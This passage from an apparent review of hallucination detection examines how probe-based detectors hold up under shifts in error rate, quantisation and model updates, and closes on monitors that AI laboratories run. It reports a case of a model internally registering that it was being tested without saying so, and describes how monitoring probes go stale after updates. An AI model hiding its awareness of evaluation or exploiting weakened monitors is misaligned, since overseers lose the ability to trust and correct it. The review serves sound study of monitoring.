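
The limit is necessary because the reasoning depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new case could swap places with any of the old ones without changing the probabilities. Questions drawn at random from the same stream of users meet this condition, but questions from a new group of users or answers from an updated model may not.

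Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee doesn't show that the detector can tell right answers from wrong ones. A detector that produces random scores can meet it by flagging 90% of all answers. The guarantee is also an average over all wrong answers. Suppose a fifth of the mistakes concern famous people, and the detector catches half of those and all the others, for 90% overall. If users start asking only about famous people, it catches only 50% of the mistakes. Such a drop is plausible because Cheang and colleagues found that detectors do much worse on mistakes based on real associations, which are more common for well-known people.

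The guarantee concerns only wrong answers, so it still holds if only the error rate changes. But such a change does affect how many of the accepted answers are wrong.

### When the error rate changes

Rathmayr and colleagues measured how well a fixed threshold works when their probe judges responses from six different models. Overall, 34.9% of the responses contained unsupported text. At this rate, a threshold of 0.5 worked almost as well as the best possible one, and the calibration error was 0.07 to 0.09. With the largest observer, the F1 score was 0.76.

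F1 fell to about 0.40 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, only about 10% of which had unsupported content, but AUROC was still 0.81 to 0.82. Calibration error reached 0.12 when measured separately for each type of task.

Much of the fall in F1 comes from the lower error rate. The detector in the table would have an F1 of 0.71 at an error rate of 34.9% and 0.46 at 10%, even though it flags the same shares of wrong and right answers. The lower AUROC on these two models probably explains some of the rest. The figures are rough, since the test included only 42 unsupported responses from GPT-4 and about 46 from GPT-3.5-turbo.

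If wrong answers otherwise look the same in both settings, and so do right ones, a developer can correct the probabilities without retraining. The odds of an error at the new rate are the detector's odds multiplied by

[*e*<sub>new</sub> / (1 − *e*<sub>new</sub>)] / [*e*<sub>old</sub> / (1 − *e*<sub>old</sub>)]

When the error rate falls from 34.9% to 10%, this factor is 0.21. A response that the detector rates as 50% likely to be wrong is then 17% likely to be wrong. To flag only the responses that are more likely wrong than right, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.83.

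Adding a second detector can also help. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged their detector's score with that of a model that marks unsupported phrases, which raised F1 on the two GPT models to between 0.56 and 0.58. They also tried using their detector only when the phrase-marking model was unsure. Compared with the phrase-marking model alone, this raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 but lowered the best achievable F1 by 0.03 to 0.04, because no single threshold suited the mix of scores from the two detectors.

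A new task can worsen calibration much more. Kapoor and colleagues tested their fine-tuned judges on 62 programming exercises, although the training data contained no programming. For LLaMA-2 7B, the judge had an AUROC of 0.80 but a calibration error of 0.46. The model solved only two of the exercises (3.2%), so the judge must have given the model's solutions, on average, a roughly 50% probability of being correct. With only two correct solutions, the AUROC is also very uncertain.

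*Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, similarly concludes that training detectors on more labelled data often improves their accuracy on familiar data but makes them harder to apply to other models and subjects. It therefore recommends that researchers report both a detector's score and how they calibrated it.

### When the large model changes

Developers often quantise a large model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This can affect a detector trained on the original model. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar effect when mismatched precision lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16, but they did not test their finished detectors on quantised models.

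Quantisation does not remove the signal. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained probes on 4-bit versions of three chat models, and the probes could still separate true answers from hallucinated ones. *DECK* (2026) compared the last-layer hidden states of Llama-3-8B at 4 and 16 bits. Their average cosine similarity was 0.98, where 1 means two vectors point the same way, and probes fitted separately at each precision gave the same result.

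At a similarity of 0.98, the difference between two vectors is still about a fifth of their length. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the direction that separated true from false answers accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the hidden states, so even a small difference could matter to a probe trained at one precision and used at another. The simplest remedy is to train the probe at the precision the system will use.

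Further training of the large model can do more damage. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes for safety-related properties, such as whether a request involves private data, after the model was fine-tuned with LoRA. Many probes did worse, but retraining them on the updated model recovered most of the loss, because the information was still there in a different direction. Privacy training did the most harm to privacy probes, while safety training left refusal probes comparatively stable. LoRA training on a quantised model did more damage than quantisation alone.

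Some probes still work after large updates to the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes carried over to models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship carried over from base models to their fully trained versions. They lost at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation on average, and a loss of that size would lower an AUROC of 0.87 to about 0.85.

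However, those probes read hidden states within the text. After the further training, probes that read the last position, which follows the text, did worse on at least one set of texts in four of the six model families, even when the researchers retrained the probes. This is a concern for knowledge detectors because many of them read the last token of the question.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale once its AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05. That test can miss a threshold that no longer works. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the AUROC does not change, but the detector in the table flags 30% of right answers instead of 15%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about this failure in probes that guard against unsafe use. After each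 update, a developer should therefore check both the share of answers the detector flags and its AUROC.

Moving a detector to a model of another size or from another company usually requires new labels. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) tried to avoid this by matching two models' hidden states on unlabelled text. The simplest probes, which use only the difference between two average hidden states, transferred best. As with FacLens, though, a knowledge detector would still need some newly graded answers to reflect what the new model has learned.

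### Searching, stopping early and passing questions on

A system can respond to a flag by looking up the answer, as Liu and colleagues' system does. How much this helps also depends on the search. Suppose the detector in the table sends 205 of 1,000 questions to a search engine, and the search corrects 80% of the wrong answers it receives but makes 5% of the right ones wrong. The number of wrong answers falls from 100 to about 51. Of those, the detector missed 30 and the search introduced about 7.

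Because Gnosis works well given only 40% of an answer, Ghasemabadi and Niu propose using it to stop a failing chain of reasoning early or to pass the question to a stronger model. They do not report how much computation either use would save.

A rough estimate of the trade-off assumes that a detector with the rates in the table runs once, 40% of the way through each answer, and that all answers are equally long. If half of 1,000 attempts would fail, stopping the flagged ones saves about 26% of the computation but loses 75 of the 500 right answers. If only a tenth would fail, it saves 12% and loses 135 of 900. The saving would be larger if wrong attempts run longer than right ones, as they may. Passing flagged questions to a stronger model could recover most of the lost answers, but that model would have to run on 43% of the questions in the first case and 21% in the second.

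Checking after every token lets a system stop sooner but creates more chances for a false alarm. In RAGTruth, an unsupported passage starts about once every 230 supported tokens and lasts about 11 tokens on average, according to the probabilities in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. A detector therefore has little time to gather evidence before the passage ends.

### Showing the score to people

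A system can show users the score and let them decide, instead of fixing a threshold. Kapoor and colleagues tested this with 181 people, in groups of about 20. Each person answered 60 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Most groups saw an answer from Mistral 7B with a confidence score, which came from one of several methods or was a random number.

People relied more on answers with high confidence scores when the scores came from a fine-tuned judge, and mostly ignored random scores. Several described their own thresholds, such as becoming sceptical below 50% or accepting anything above 45%. One wrote that when they had no idea of the answer themselves, they relied on the model regardless of its confidence.

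The scores helped the weakest participants more than they raised average accuracy. The largest differences were between people who had help from a model and people who had none. Participants found out after each question whether they had been right, so they could learn how far to trust the model even without a score. Users normally don't get this feedback, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that scores could matter more to them. The study had about 20 people in each group, so it is better evidence that people respond to confidence scores than that the scores improve their decisions.

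### Monitors that laboratories run

AI companies also use internal monitors in production, but the ones they have described are mainly for detecting misconduct. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic wants more of them because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less about what they are doing. Some of the company's production monitors are now based on tools that translate hidden states into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

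*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two copies of the large model, one to describe a hidden state in words and the other to rebuild the state from that description. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The tool is as large as the models it explains, so it is not a small detector.

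Anthropic also has Claude judge its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At these rates, if the stronger classifier would flag one conversation in 1,000, only about 7% of Claude's flags would match it. The system also gives each conversation a priority for human review, and it caught 94% of the high-priority cases.

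These results provide little evidence about detecting missing knowledge, because a misconduct monitor and a detector of missing knowledge use different labels. Either problem can occur without the other, as when a model gives a wrong birthday without any misconduct or helps with a cyberattack while getting every fact right. Even for monitoring in general, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

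No one appears to have publicly tested a knowledge detector that reads the hidden states of a current frontier model. Published experiments have used open models, most with no more than about 70 billion parameters, and only the companies that own closed models can run such a test on them. Outside researchers could test an observer on the text these closed models write, but RAGTruth is too old for that.
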